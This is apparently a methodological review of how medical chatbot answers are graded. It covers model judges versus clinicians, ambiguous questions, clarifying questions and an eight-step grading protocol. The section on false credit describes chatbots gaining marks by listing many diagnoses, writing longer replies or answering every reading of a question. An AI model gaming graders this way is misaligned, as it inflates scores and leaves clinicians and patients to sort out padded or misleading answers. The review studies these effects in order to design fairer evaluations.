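A language model judge and a clinician can give an answer the same mark for unrelated reasons. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, April 2026) examined how model judges decide whether an answer to a patient's question is complete. In one case, a pregnant user asked about lifting weights, and both the clinician and the judge called the chatbot's answer incomplete. The clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge marked the answer incomplete because it lacked a list of warning signs and of conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make lifting unsafe.

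When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2% and did not overlap in 30.2%. A chatbot improved using the judge's comments might therefore add material that the clinician considered unnecessary and still leave out an important warning.

The judges were also poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. DeLucia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Random guessing would give 0.5. Three models, each tested with several sets of instructions, scored between 0.49 and 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

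Changing the instructions made the language models stricter or more lenient without making them much more accurate. In a set of 540 answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health, clinicians considered 34% incomplete. Llama 3.3, using a simple three-point scale, flagged almost none of these. GPT-5 Mini, using a checklist written for each question, flagged nearly all of them, but only 34% of the answers it flagged were incomplete. That matches the share in the whole set, so it must have flagged nearly every answer.

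These results depend heavily on language models even where they appear to describe clinicians. GPT-5 Mini, which was also one of the judges, decided whether the reasons matched. In the HealthBench part of the study, clinicians wrote the criteria for a complete answer, but GPT-4.1 decided whether each answer met them. The 540 answers are better evidence because clinicians identified the omissions themselves. The judges did worst on these answers, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.56.

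## When should an alternative reading earn credit?

An answer that is true under one reading of a question can still mislead a person who meant something else, so being true under some reading isn't enough to earn credit. Sometimes the best response is to ask what the person meant. How far a grader should accept other readings depends on how people will use the chatbot and what could happen if it misinterprets a question.

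### The case for each standard

The main argument for strict grading is that anyone can repeat it. Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, tested AI systems on 4,180 questions about data from continuous glucose monitors, which people with diabetes wear to track their blood sugar. A program calculated each reference answer from the wearer's data, so another researcher can run it again and get the same number. Strict grading also gives researchers few chances to favour one model, because the reference answers exist before any model replies.

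A program can calculate an answer only after somebody has decided what the question means. One question in Cui and colleagues' study was "How was my blood glucose yesterday?" A good reply could give the day's average, point out a sharp drop or show a graph, but the reference answer covered only one of these, which the researchers chose by discussion. "This afternoon" might start at noon or at one o'clock, which would give different numbers. Gemini 3.0 Pro got 94% of the values right on computer-generated questions with a clear meaning, but 88% on questions adapted from interviews with three users. The researchers attribute many of the errors to ambiguity, but don't report how many rejected answers were valid alternatives.

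Multi-reading grading does not penalise a system for taking "afternoon" to start at one o'clock. It measures whether the answer is clinically correct, while strict grading also measures whether the model's reading of the question matches the one the test's author intended.

A question that specifies "between noon and 5 p.m." has one right answer, so the grader needs no discretion. A defender of strict grading could therefore argue that researchers should fix ambiguous questions instead of relaxing the grading. But patients and busy doctors rarely write so precisely, so a test made only of precise questions would show little about how a chatbot handles ordinary ones.

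One way around this is to let the chatbot ask which reading is meant. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) does this with EHR-ChatQA, a set of 366 tasks based on hospital databases. For example, "How many emergency patients are there?" could refer to urgent admissions or to people who came in through the emergency room. A language model plays the user. It is given the intended meaning but opens with a vague question, and the chatbot can ask for details before answering. The researchers then mark the final answer strictly, which is fairer than usual because the chatbot could ask what the user meant.

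Graders can use a simpler rule when an answer differs from the reference only in detail. In *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, graders treat the reference answer as guidance and can give full marks for completeness to an answer that omits some of the reference's details, as long as the question didn't require them.

### Records, treatment and patients

When a doctor wants a fact from a record, strict grading works well if the question specifies the test and the period. If the question leaves out either one, answers based on other readings often deserve credit, because the doctor can see what the answer covers and look up the rest.

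A correct answer can still do harm. Suppose a patient is worried about low blood sugar. Their average glucose yesterday was normal, but their level fell dangerously low during the night. "Your average was normal" correctly answers one reading of their question, but it would falsely reassure them.

Cahoon and colleagues describe a similar problem in a real record. Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about the history of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas) in a patient who had come in with upper abdominal discomfort. It reported two alcohol-related episodes, in December 2020 and May 2022. It left out two later admissions, in June and August 2022, when the patient's level of lipase, an enzyme that usually rises in pancreatitis, was normal. A lenient grader could defend the reply as a list of confirmed episodes, but Cahoon and colleagues warn that the omission could mislead a doctor trying to work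 out the cause of the new symptoms.

A single reference answer is often too narrow for treatment questions, such as the one about ear wax. But a grader who accepts other answers may also credit a guess about the patient. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell when such a guess matters, using scores that doctors calculate to guide decisions.

One of these, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. If some facts are missing, let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals still possible. The available information is sufficient if:

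S_min ≥ 2 or S_max < 2

An 80-year-old with heart failure already has 2 points, so the patient is at high risk whatever the other facts are. But if a patient has high blood pressure, no heart failure or diabetes, and an unknown age and stroke history, the total could be from 1 to 4. A chatbot that says this patient is not at high risk has assumed that they are under 75 and have never had a stroke. Its answer would be correct for some patients, but it shouldn't earn credit as an alternative reading, because the question is clear and the chatbot guessed the missing facts.

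Patients are less able than doctors to notice that a chatbot has misunderstood them. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may be fine for most people but unsuitable for someone with certain health conditions. Patients also may not know which details matter. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of real conversations with chatbots, describes a patient who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something they could act on. Graders should therefore be more careful about crediting a guess when the user is a patient.

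### When to state an assumption and when to ask

A chatbot can often handle a small ambiguity by stating how it interpreted the question. The system that Cui and colleagues built states the period it analysed, so a user who meant different hours can notice the mismatch. This statement takes a few seconds to read and makes a valid alternative interpretation much safer.

If different readings would lead to different actions, a clarifying question is usually better. Watanabe and colleagues argue that a chatbot should ask only when the missing information could change the conclusion, because unnecessary questions in an emergency and unnecessary invasive tests can both harm patients. Models sometimes misjudge whether they have enough information. Watanabe and colleagues showed five models pairs of cases and asked which one contained enough information for a decision. When they added a relevant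 fact to the other case, but still not enough for a decision, Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3%, even with its reasoning setting on high. The model seems to have judged whether the information was sufficient partly by how much of it there was.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports that obtaining the context a patient had left out helped far more than rewording the question. Some systems that did not obtain this context gave the same wrong diagnosis every time, so repeating a question and checking for consistent answers, as in the sleep medicine study, would not have exposed the missing information.

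Many people seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues interviewed ten people who had tried two chatbots on their own symptoms. Eight preferred the one that asked questions for four turns before answering. In a later trial, 130 people each used an ordinary Gemini model and a version trained to ask questions. Comparing the two directly, they rated the questioning version as more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference on efficiency or on which one they would use next time. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of the difference, and participants rated their experience, not medical accuracy.

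How a chatbot asks questions also matters. In another interview study, the chatbot scattered its questions through long answers, and only one participant in ten answered them directly. One participant thought they were rhetorical.

### How evaluations credit clarifying questions

EHR-ChatQA gives a chatbot 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not, so asking a clarifying question helps only if it leads to the right answer. This scoring is simple, but a model that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks first.

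*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct guesses can hide a model's failure to ask for the information it needs. On an earlier medical test, a mid-sized model answered about 60% to 70% of cases correctly from only the incomplete information. Huang and colleagues' own test therefore records separately whether the model gathered enough information to determine the answer. It also includes several versions of each problem, with the same opening information but different correct answers, so always guessing the most likely answer doesn't work. The models they tested often stopped asking questions too soon.

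*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) also measures excessive questioning. The researchers took existing exam questions, including medical ones, and removed details that the answer depends on. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. A model judge plays the user and reveals only what the chatbot asks for. Besides accuracy, the researchers report how often the chatbot obtained every missing detail before answering, and how often it asked an unnecessary question once it had them all.

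They also used this approach to train a model, which required setting a penalty for each mistake. The model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking a question that sought none of the missing details. It earned 1 point for a question that covered all of them. Penalizing premature answers more heavily makes sense for most treatment advice, but less so in an emergency, where delay is also dangerous.

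Another option is to test whether a system recognises ambiguity. *SCARE* (2025) includes vague questions about hospital records, such as "Weight?" When GPT-5 mini handled each question in a single step, it recognised only 44% of the ambiguous ones. A two-stage method raised this to 74%, but the share of warnings that were false also rose, from about 25% to 32%.

Some benchmarks give credit for asking a clarifying question, which can change scores a lot. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model whose training examples included focused questions and stated assumptions. On the harder part of HealthBench, the model scored 47.3 for seeking context, compared with 22.9 for the general model it was built on. The gain in accuracy was much smaller, from 34.9 to 44.0. Two models with similar medical knowledge could therefore rank differently depending on how much weight a benchmark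 gives to asking questions.

### Three sources of false credit

A grader who accepts several readings may also give more false credit (f in the formula for ranking reversals). Long lists, long answers and interpretations invented after the fact can all increase it.

The problem with lists is that a model can include the right answer without knowing that it is right. Buckley and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5 only the opening words of 50 difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal had published the cases since the start of 2025, after the model's training data ended, so GPT-5 could not have memorised them. A full case presentation is typically about 1,080 words long. These are the shares that GPT-5 "solved" from 50 or fewer tokens, or about 40 words:

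| What counted as solving the case | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| The correct diagnosis was among ten | 42% |
| The correct diagnosis was among three | 14% |
| The correct diagnosis came first | 12% |

Counting ten diagnoses instead of three tripled the apparent success rate. PrecepTron, the model judge trained on physicians' scores, graded the answers. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that one of the successes they present was borderline, but they don't think leniency explains the whole result. They suggest that the scoring rules may give more credit for good guesses than for clinical reasoning.

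A list of ten possible diseases is a reasonable reply to a doctor who asks what might be wrong with a patient. If the doctor asked for the diagnosis, the list would not deserve full marks, because the doctor would still have to choose among the ten.

The effect is probably smaller when the model has more information. According to allenlimd's critique, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, an older model, o1-preview, put the correct diagnosis first in 66.3% of 101 cases and included it among ten diagnoses in 81.2%. The critique also describes a scoring guide for treatment decisions that offers 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. In another case, the model's plan received 1 point out of 2 even though it proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who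 turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel condition.

A chatbot can likewise exploit grading that accepts several readings by answering every one it can think of. A reply that gives both the pumping function and the valve finding from the May heart scan would help most doctors. But covering several readings stops being useful when the user has to pick out the right answer from many that conflict or don't apply.

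Length can raise scores even when the answer isn't a list. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, Ozcan and Allaf (2026) had three orthodontists rate replies to 60 invented patient messages in English and Turkish. The orthodontists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including accuracy, empathy and comprehensiveness, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers excluded 48 incomplete Turkish replies from Gemini, leaving 312. They ranked the models on the 180 English replies to keep the comparison balanced.

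| Model | Average length in words | Average score | Score adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 547 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| GPT-4o | 288 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 265 | 3.85 | 3.94 |

The adjusted scores estimate what each model would have received if all the replies had been the same length. Gemini's lead disappeared after the adjustment, and in one of the statistical models it scored slightly below Claude. Across all 312 replies, the correlation between length and total score was 0.75, so length could account for about 56% of the variation in scores (0.75² ≈ 0.56).

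Gemini may still have deserved its extra marks, because a reply that covers more of a patient's concerns needs more words, and adjusting for length can remove credit that a model has earned. The three models had similar accuracy scores both before and after the adjustment, and Gemini's original lead came from comprehensiveness, empathy and personalisation. The study therefore shows that long replies can score higher on overall quality, but not that the orthodontists mistook wrong statements for right ones. The scoring criteria matter too, since the surgeons in the Turkish breast cancer study marked Gemini down for unnecessary detail.

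A grader may also justify a fluent, confident answer after the fact, by finding a question that it answers correctly and then deciding that the user could have meant that question. In the pancreatitis case, "confirmed episodes only" might be a sensible reading, or it might occur to the grader only because the model left out the other admissions. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and testing it would require comparing the readings that graders accept before and after they see the answers.

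The closest evidence comes from Malaviya and colleagues, who studied general questions, few of them medical. People and language models compared pairs of answers, seeing either the question alone or the question with details about what the user wanted. With the details, agreement between graders rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, and graders based fewer judgements on superficial qualities such as style. In some comparisons, the details changed which of the two models ranked higher. Graders who don't know what the user meant apparently make different guesses, and a polished answer may influence those guesses. Writing down the acceptable readings before grading would remove much of the opportunity for that influence.

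### A three-part test

An answer that misses the reference should earn credit if it passes all three parts of this test:

1. The person asking could plausibly have meant this reading.
2. The answer is correct under this reading.
3. Acting on the answer would be safe if the person had meant another plausible reading.

The first two parts are close to the rule physicians used to approve readings in Cahoon and colleagues' experiment. The third part is stricter than ordinary multi-reading grading, as these invented answers show. The first three answers are about the heart ultrasound, and the last is about yesterday's glucose.

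| Answer | Plausible reading? | Correct? | Safe under other readings? | Credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The May scan showed a moderately leaking mitral valve. | Yes | Yes | Yes, the doctor can see that the pumping function is missing | Yes |
| The last complete scan, in January, showed normal pumping function. | Yes | Yes | No, the doctor may not realise that it has since fallen | No |
| The May scan showed a blood clot in the heart. | Yes | No | No | No |
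| Your average glucose was normal. (It also fell dangerously low.) | Yes | Yes | No, the patient may not find out about the low | No |

The January answer would pass if it added that a shorter scan in May had found an ejection fraction of 40%. The glucose answer would pass if it mentioned the low reading. A clarifying question makes no claim to check, so it needs a separate grade, based on whether the user's reply could change what they should do.

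The third part requires clinical judgement, and clinicians may disagree about what is safe. Applying it only to alternative answers could also put them at a disadvantage. The reference answer about the heart ultrasound might fail, because it leaves out the leaking valve. Graders should therefore ask the same safety question about answers that match the reference. Otherwise, a model could gain an advantage just by guessing which reading the researchers chose.

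## How should a study grade answers when several readings are valid?

Researchers should decide which readings count before anyone sees a chatbot's answers, and report accuracy both with and without credit for alternative readings. The protocol below does this in eight steps. None of the studies in this section followed all eight, but several tried individual steps.

1. Reword questions that don't need to be ambiguous.
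2. Have clinicians list the valid readings of each question, with a reference answer for each, before they see any output.
3. Hide the models' names and randomise the order of the answers.
4. Train the graders on shared examples.
5. Give each answer one of four marks: matches reference, valid alternative, wrong or unsafe.
6. Write down the reading behind every valid alternative.
7. Have another clinician settle disagreements.
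8. Report the strict and multi-reading scores side by side, with the uncertainty in the ranking.

### Fixing the questions and the readings

To find ambiguous questions, researchers can ask two or three clinicians to independently write down how they interpret each one. If their interpretations differ because the question lacks a date or a test that a real user would normally supply, the researchers should add it. The heart-ultrasound question should stay as it is, because busy doctors ask questions that way.

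Rewording can change what a question means. *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) used 100 questions that people had posted online about a hospital stay, each with a clinician's shorter version. One person asked whether their 88-year-old mother had needed the antibiotics she received. The clinician reworded this to ask why she received them. "She had developed pneumonia" fully answers the clinician's version but only implies an answer to the original. A second person should therefore compare each reworded question with the original.

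At least two clinicians should then list the readings independently, since one may miss a reading that another finds obvious. For each reading, they write a reference answer, note where in the record it comes from, and state what an answer must mention to be safe. An answer about the January heart scan, for example, would also have to mention the weaker pumping function in May. The researchers choose one reading in advance as the reference for strict grading.

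The list discourages graders from inventing readings to suit an answer, and it also gives automatic methods something reliable to compare answers with. Soni and Demner-Fushman collected 2,800 answers from 28 AI systems, and three medical students judged whether each one answered the question. The researchers then ranked the systems automatically by how close their answers were in meaning to a reference text. When a clinician had written the reference, Kendall's tau between the automatic ranking and the students' ranking reached 0.56. When the reference was the question combined with the key sentences from the patient's notes, the same similarity measure gave a negative tau.

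A tau of 0.56 means that about 78% of pairs of systems were in the same order. The 28 systems form 378 pairs, so roughly 83 were reversed. The graders were students, so the automatic rankings might match practising clinicians' less well. Each question had only one clinician-written reference answer, so the study can't show how much using several would help. It does show that changing the reference answer can reverse a ranking even when the systems' answers and the scoring method stay the same.

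### Hiding the models and training the graders

Graders who know which model wrote an answer may mark it according to the model's reputation. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies in which people graded health-related output. Of these, 41 (29%) reported hiding the source of the answers, 20 had not hidden it, and 80 did not report whether they had.

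Removing the model's name may not hide which model wrote an answer, because models have recognisable habits. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, five experts graded five models' answers about bone stress injuries. The researchers put all the answers in the same format, deleted each model's typical opening and closing phrases, and left out the reference lists. But graders can't assess sources they can't see, so researchers should delete only material that doesn't affect the marks. They can also ask the graders afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. In the German drug information study, the graders recognised nearly every ChatGPT answer.

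Grading answers in random order keeps a grader's tiredness or growing strictness from affecting one model more than another. The same grader should also mark every model's answer to a given question, so that a harsh grader lowers all the models' scores together. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) did both in *CQA-EVAL*. Six physicians assessed 300 answers to 100 patient questions, with three physicians per answer. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. The researchers kept the three answers to a question in the same batch, and randomised each question's batch and its position within the batch.

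Training should teach graders what the marks mean, using questions that are not in the test. In a preprint of their review, Tam and colleagues recommend a checklist that defines each grading option, and report that few studies had published one. Soni and Demner-Fushman had a physician review each student's first five ratings. The physician corrected obvious mistakes but let real differences of opinion stand. Leaving those differences alone matters because graders trained to accept only one reading of every example will agree well with each other but reject valid alternatives.

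Graders may still disagree after training. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers about mental health, using 22 safety criteria. Ten clinicians reviewed 30 of the conversations in two rounds and attended sessions to align their marking. Three clinicians marked each conversation without seeing one another's marks or the chatbot's name. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.55, which Mock and colleagues attribute to real differences in clinical judgement. The figure covers both rounds, so agreement may have been higher by the end.

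### Four marks and a written reading

Marking answers only as "correct" or "wrong" would hide information a study needs to compare strict and clinician grading. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark five models' answers to the 3,800 questions in MedQADE. The physicians used the reference answer as guidance and could accept different wording or detail if the core medical meaning was the same. They marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. A mark of "correct" doesn't show how closely an answer matched the reference, so readers can't calculate a separate strict score from these marks.

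Four marks solve this problem. The examples are again about the heart ultrasound.

| Mark | Example | Strict score | Multi-reading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches reference | The May scan showed an ejection fraction of 40%. | 1 | 1 |
| Valid alternative | The May scan showed a moderately leaking mitral valve. | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | The May scan showed healthy valves. | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe | The last complete scan, in January, showed normal pumping function. | 0 | 0 |

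The January answer is true under one reading but fails the safety part of the three-part test for credit. An answer can also match the reference and still be unsafe, so graders who choose "unsafe" should record whether the answer matched. Researchers can then calculate a strict score from matching alone. Graders should also choose "unsafe" rather than "wrong" for a false statement that could cause harm.

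There is no mark for "partly correct" because graders find it hard to use consistently. Soni and Demner-Fushman's students could choose "yes", "partially" or "no" when judging whether an answer addressed the question, and all three students agreed on only 40.2% of answers. Counting "partially" as "yes" raised this to 75.7%. Merging categories always raises agreement, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose, from 0.35 to 0.55. The clinicians in SAFE-Teen had trouble with partial marks too. Graders can decide whether an incomplete answer deserves credit by checking it against the facts clinicians listed as essential for that reading.

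Graders need to look at the whole answer to see which reading it addresses, but it may be better to check the facts one sentence at a time. Bologna and colleagues had physicians use both methods and measured agreement using Randolph's kappa, which assumes that graders marking at random would use every category equally often.

| What the physicians judged | Kappa for whole answers | Kappa for single sentences |
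|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevance to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Whether the answer explains risks | 0.24 | 0.43 |

With three categories, the kappas for correctness correspond to raw agreement of about 83% and 93%. Agreement on relevance shows the opposite pattern, probably because a sentence that looks irrelevant alone can make sense as part of a longer explanation. Agreement on risks was low with both methods. To judge risks, a grader has to notice what an answer leaves out. A list of essential warnings should make this easier, but Bologna and colleagues did not test one.

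The grading method also changed the ranking. When physicians judged the correctness of whole answers, the human physician's answers scored 0.78, behind GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama (0.93). When they judged single sentences, the human answers scored 0.99, ahead of GPT-4 (0.98) and Llama (0.93). Bologna and colleagues suspect that graders confused length with quality, since the human answers were the shortest. Graders may also have marked whole answers down for missing information, which they can't do when judging one sentence at a time. A study that grades single sentences therefore needs a separate check for omissions.

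Scoring one criterion at a time may help with other judgements too. When Mock and colleagues tried several sets of instructions for model judges on eight conversations, scoring each criterion separately produced more ratings with a clear majority than scoring several together. Human graders could do the same by applying the three-part test to each unexpected answer one question at a time, then basing the mark on the three replies.

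For each valid alternative, the grader also writes out the question that the answer addresses, such as "What did the May scan show about the valves?" If that reading is not on the clinicians' list, another clinician should decide whether it is plausible after seeing only the original question and the proposed reading, so that the quality of the answer's writing can't influence the decision. If the clinician accepts the reading, the researchers add it to the list and recheck every other model's answer to that question, so that the model that prompted the new reading isn't the only one to benefit from it.

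### Settling disagreements

Two clinicians should mark each answer independently, and a third should mark those on which they differ, without seeing the earlier marks. For 3,600 of MedQADE's questions, two physicians marked each of the five answers. Their marks did not produce a majority on 2,770 of the 18,000 answers, or about 15%. A tenth physician then marked these questions and settled 91.6% of the disputed answers.

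The extra physician also created 120 new ties. A tie can occur when one of the original two physicians has abstained and the extra one disagrees with the other. In the end, 2.0% of the answers in MedQADE had no majority, and Philipp and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures.

Leaving out 2% of answers could matter in a close comparison. If two models each answer 100 questions, 2% of the 200 answers is four, which could move the gap between the models by up to 4 points. Researchers can show how much this matters by calculating the gap twice, once with every unresolved answer decided in model A's favour and once in model B's.

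Graders also need a way to say that a question is outside their expertise. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest MedQADE questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. If physicians had been required to grade every answer, some of those grades would have been guesses. When a grader abstains, the study should send the answer to a clinician from the right specialty.

Researchers should keep all the original marks after a third clinician settles a disagreement. The final marks alone would make the grading look more certain than it was, and the originals show whether disagreements affected one model more than another.

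### Reporting both scores

A reader should be able to see both scores, the credit that separates them, and how uncertain each gap is. Here are the results for the invented models A and B, supposing that every gain came from a valid alternative:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 70 | 62 | A leads by 8 | B ahead by 3 to A ahead by 19 |
| Valid alternatives | 5 | 20 | B gains 15 more | 6 to 24 more |
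| Multi-reading score | 75 | 82 | B leads by 7 | A ahead by 3 to B ahead by 17 |

The intervals are paired, which means that they compare the two models question by question. If only A is correct on b of the n questions and only B on c, an approximate interval for the difference in accuracy is:

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

For strict grading, b is 20, c is 12 and n is 100, so the models' lead is 8 ± 11 points. Both intervals for the lead include zero, but the interval for the difference in gains does not. These results match those of McNemar's test.

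Another method, the bootstrap, also works with more than two models. Researchers use a computer to draw 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and rank all the models again by their marks on the drawn questions. They repeat this thousands of times and report how often each model came first. In this example, A would come first in about nine out of ten repetitions under strict grading, and B in about nine out of ten under multi-reading grading.

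Philipp and colleagues used the bootstrap in this way, keeping all the marks for each question together. They point out that the intervals reflect only the choice of questions and treat the panel of physicians as fixed. Other physicians might have marked differently. A study with few graders should therefore also show the ranking each grader's marks would produce, as the breast cancer study with four surgeons did for its ratings.

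Sometimes a study should conclude that it cannot reliably rank the chatbots. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis* compared five chatbots on 61 questions about a common vaginal infection. The paired analysis found no overall difference in safety, and the intervals were wide. The researchers concluded that their findings did not establish a stable ranking.

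### Separating the grader from the instruction

The eight steps show how much credit alternative readings earn, but not why researchers and clinicians give different scores. To find out why, a study needs a two-by-two design, in which both groups grade the same answers under both instructions.

Nobody should mark the same answer twice. A clinician who has just rejected the valve answer under strict instructions may hesitate to accept it under multi-reading instructions, or may accept it to make up for the earlier rejection. The simplest solution is to divide the questions in half:

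| Grader | Questions 1–50 | Questions 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | Strict | Multi-reading |
| Researcher 2 | Multi-reading | Strict |
| Clinician 1 | Strict | Multi-reading |
| Clinician 2 | Multi-reading | Strict |

Every answer receives one mark from each combination of grader and instruction. Each person uses both instructions, so one person's general harshness affects the strict and multi-reading scores about equally. All four should do their strict half first, because they might find it hard to go back to a single reference answer after studying the list of readings, but this order means that practice and tiredness affect only the multi-reading marks. A larger study could check for this by having some graders use one instruction throughout.

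Both groups of graders need the same questions, records and grading training. If only the clinicians could open the patient's record, for example, the study would measure the effect of access to the record as well as clinical training. Under strict instructions, graders see one reference answer and decide whether the reply matches it. Under multi-reading instructions, they also see the list of readings and use the four marks.

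These invented results are for models A and B on 100 questions:

| | Strict | Multi-reading | Shift towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A 70, B 62 (A leads by 8) | A 74, B 76 (B leads by 2) | 10 points |
| Clinicians | A 71, B 65 (A leads by 6) | A 75, B 82 (B leads by 7) | 13 points |
| Shift towards B | 2 points | 5 points | |

Changing the instruction moves the comparison towards B by 10 points among researchers and 13 among clinicians, an average of 11.5. Changing the grader moves it by 2 points under strict instructions and 5 under multi-reading instructions, an average of 3.5. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the instruction, and it would have occurred even if only researchers had graded the answers.

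A study that compared only researchers grading strictly with clinicians accepting several readings would show a total shift of 15 points, from A leading by 8 to B leading by 7, but not how much came from the instructions and how much from the graders. The same total could come from a very different split. If A still led by 6 when researchers accepted several readings, and B already led by 5 when clinicians graded strictly, the instructions would account for 2 points and the graders for 13.

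In the table, the instruction's effect is also 3 points larger among clinicians than among researchers. Clinicians might recognise valid alternatives that researchers miss, or they might give more false credit, and the written readings would help to tell which. With 100 questions, though, this difference could easily be chance, and so could the average grader effect of 3.5 points.

Two graders per group are enough to fill in the assignment table but too few to draw conclusions about a profession. If clinician 1 and clinician 2 both happened to be lenient, their leniency would look like an effect of clinical training. A convincing study would need several graders in each group.

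### What CHART and QUEST require

Two existing guidelines cover parts of this protocol. *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) provides a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems for studies that test chatbots' health advice. In all, 531 people took part in both rounds of a survey about its contents, and a panel of 48, including four patient partners, agreed on the final version.

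Under CHART, researchers must define the reference standard and describe how they assessed the answers. They must also report the number and characteristics of the assessors, and whether the assessors knew which chatbot they were assessing. Finally, they must describe how any answers differed from the reference and report any assessment of harmful or misleading answers. A count of valid alternatives would fit under the description of differences, but no item requires one.

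A study can follow the CHART reporting checklist fully and still grade strictly. A companion article, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), illustrates the checklist with an invented study of advice about appendicitis. In that study, a surgical resident and a patient partner mark an answer as correct only if it matches one guideline's recommendation. An answer that gives no clinical decision is incorrect, so a chatbot that only asked a sensible clarifying question would be marked wrong. According to the article, its examples show how to fill in the checklist and are not models of good method.

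*Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice about recurrent mouth ulcers, makes the same distinction. The researchers used CHART to make their reporting clearer, but did not treat the completed checklist as proof that their grading method was valid.

QUEST, the framework that Tam and colleagues developed from their review, divides a study into three phases: planning, implementation and adjudication, and scoring and review. During planning, the team defines what counts as success and chooses the sample size, the graders' checklist, and the number and background of the graders. Tam and colleagues also recommend that studies hide the source of the answers and report how they did so.

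QUEST recommends at least 130 samples for decision support and patients' questions. The decision-support studies in the review had a median of 22 samples and two graders, so 130 samples would be a large improvement, but detecting a gap like the one between A and B takes roughly 400 questions. QUEST treats accuracy and relevance as separate qualities, which helps graders notice a true answer to the wrong question. Researchers must still decide which readings of a question are valid.

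### A cheaper version

Clinicians' time is the main cost. In CQA-EVAL, physicians took an average of 239 seconds to assess a whole answer and 460 seconds to assess up to six of its sentences separately. At 239 seconds per answer, two clinicians would need about 27 hours in total to each mark all 200 answers from models A and B, not counting time to settle disagreements. Bologna and colleagues paid their physicians $25 an hour. At that rate, the marking would cost about $665, but many clinicians would charge much more.

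Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated strongly with ratings based on six, and took about as long as judging the whole answer. Rating a sample of sentences works for estimating a model's average quality, but it is riskier when one bad sentence can make an answer unsafe. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is dangerous, a random sample of three will leave it out five times out of eight.

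A better way to save time is to have researchers do the strict grading and ask clinicians to review only the answers that don't match the reference, plus a random sample of those that do. In the example, clinicians would review the 68 of 200 answers that don't match and a quarter of the 132 that do. Those 101 answers would take two clinicians about 13 hours between them. A model judge could do the strict grading instead, if the researchers have checked it against clinicians.

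The sample of matches is necessary because reviewing only the misses can raise a model's score but never lower it, as in the Finnish breast cancer study. Clinicians may find that a matching answer contains a dangerous addition or that the reference is wrong. They should see matches and misses mixed together, without the researchers' marks. Clinicians who know that every answer has already failed may look for reasons to pass an answer, or may assume that the first grader was right. Mock and colleagues took a similar precaution by having clinicians record their own marks before seeing the model judge's.

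A small sample can't rule out a modest problem, though it can reveal a widespread one. A quarter of A's 70 matches is about 18 answers. If nine of the 70 were faulty, a random sample of 18 would miss all nine about 6% of the time. Nine marks is more than A's lead under strict grading. If the clinicians reject even one match, they should review the rest of the matches for both models.

Researchers can also save money by having only one person grade most answers. Soni and Demner-Fushman ranked 28 systems on whether they answered the question, using one of three students' marks for each answer. This ranking had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking based on all three students' marks. Some of that agreement was automatic, because the single marks were part of the full set. Using single marks would also be more likely to change the order of two closely matched models than of most pairs among the 28 systems.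 One mark per answer can't show where graders disagree, so a second clinician should still mark a random sample of the answers.

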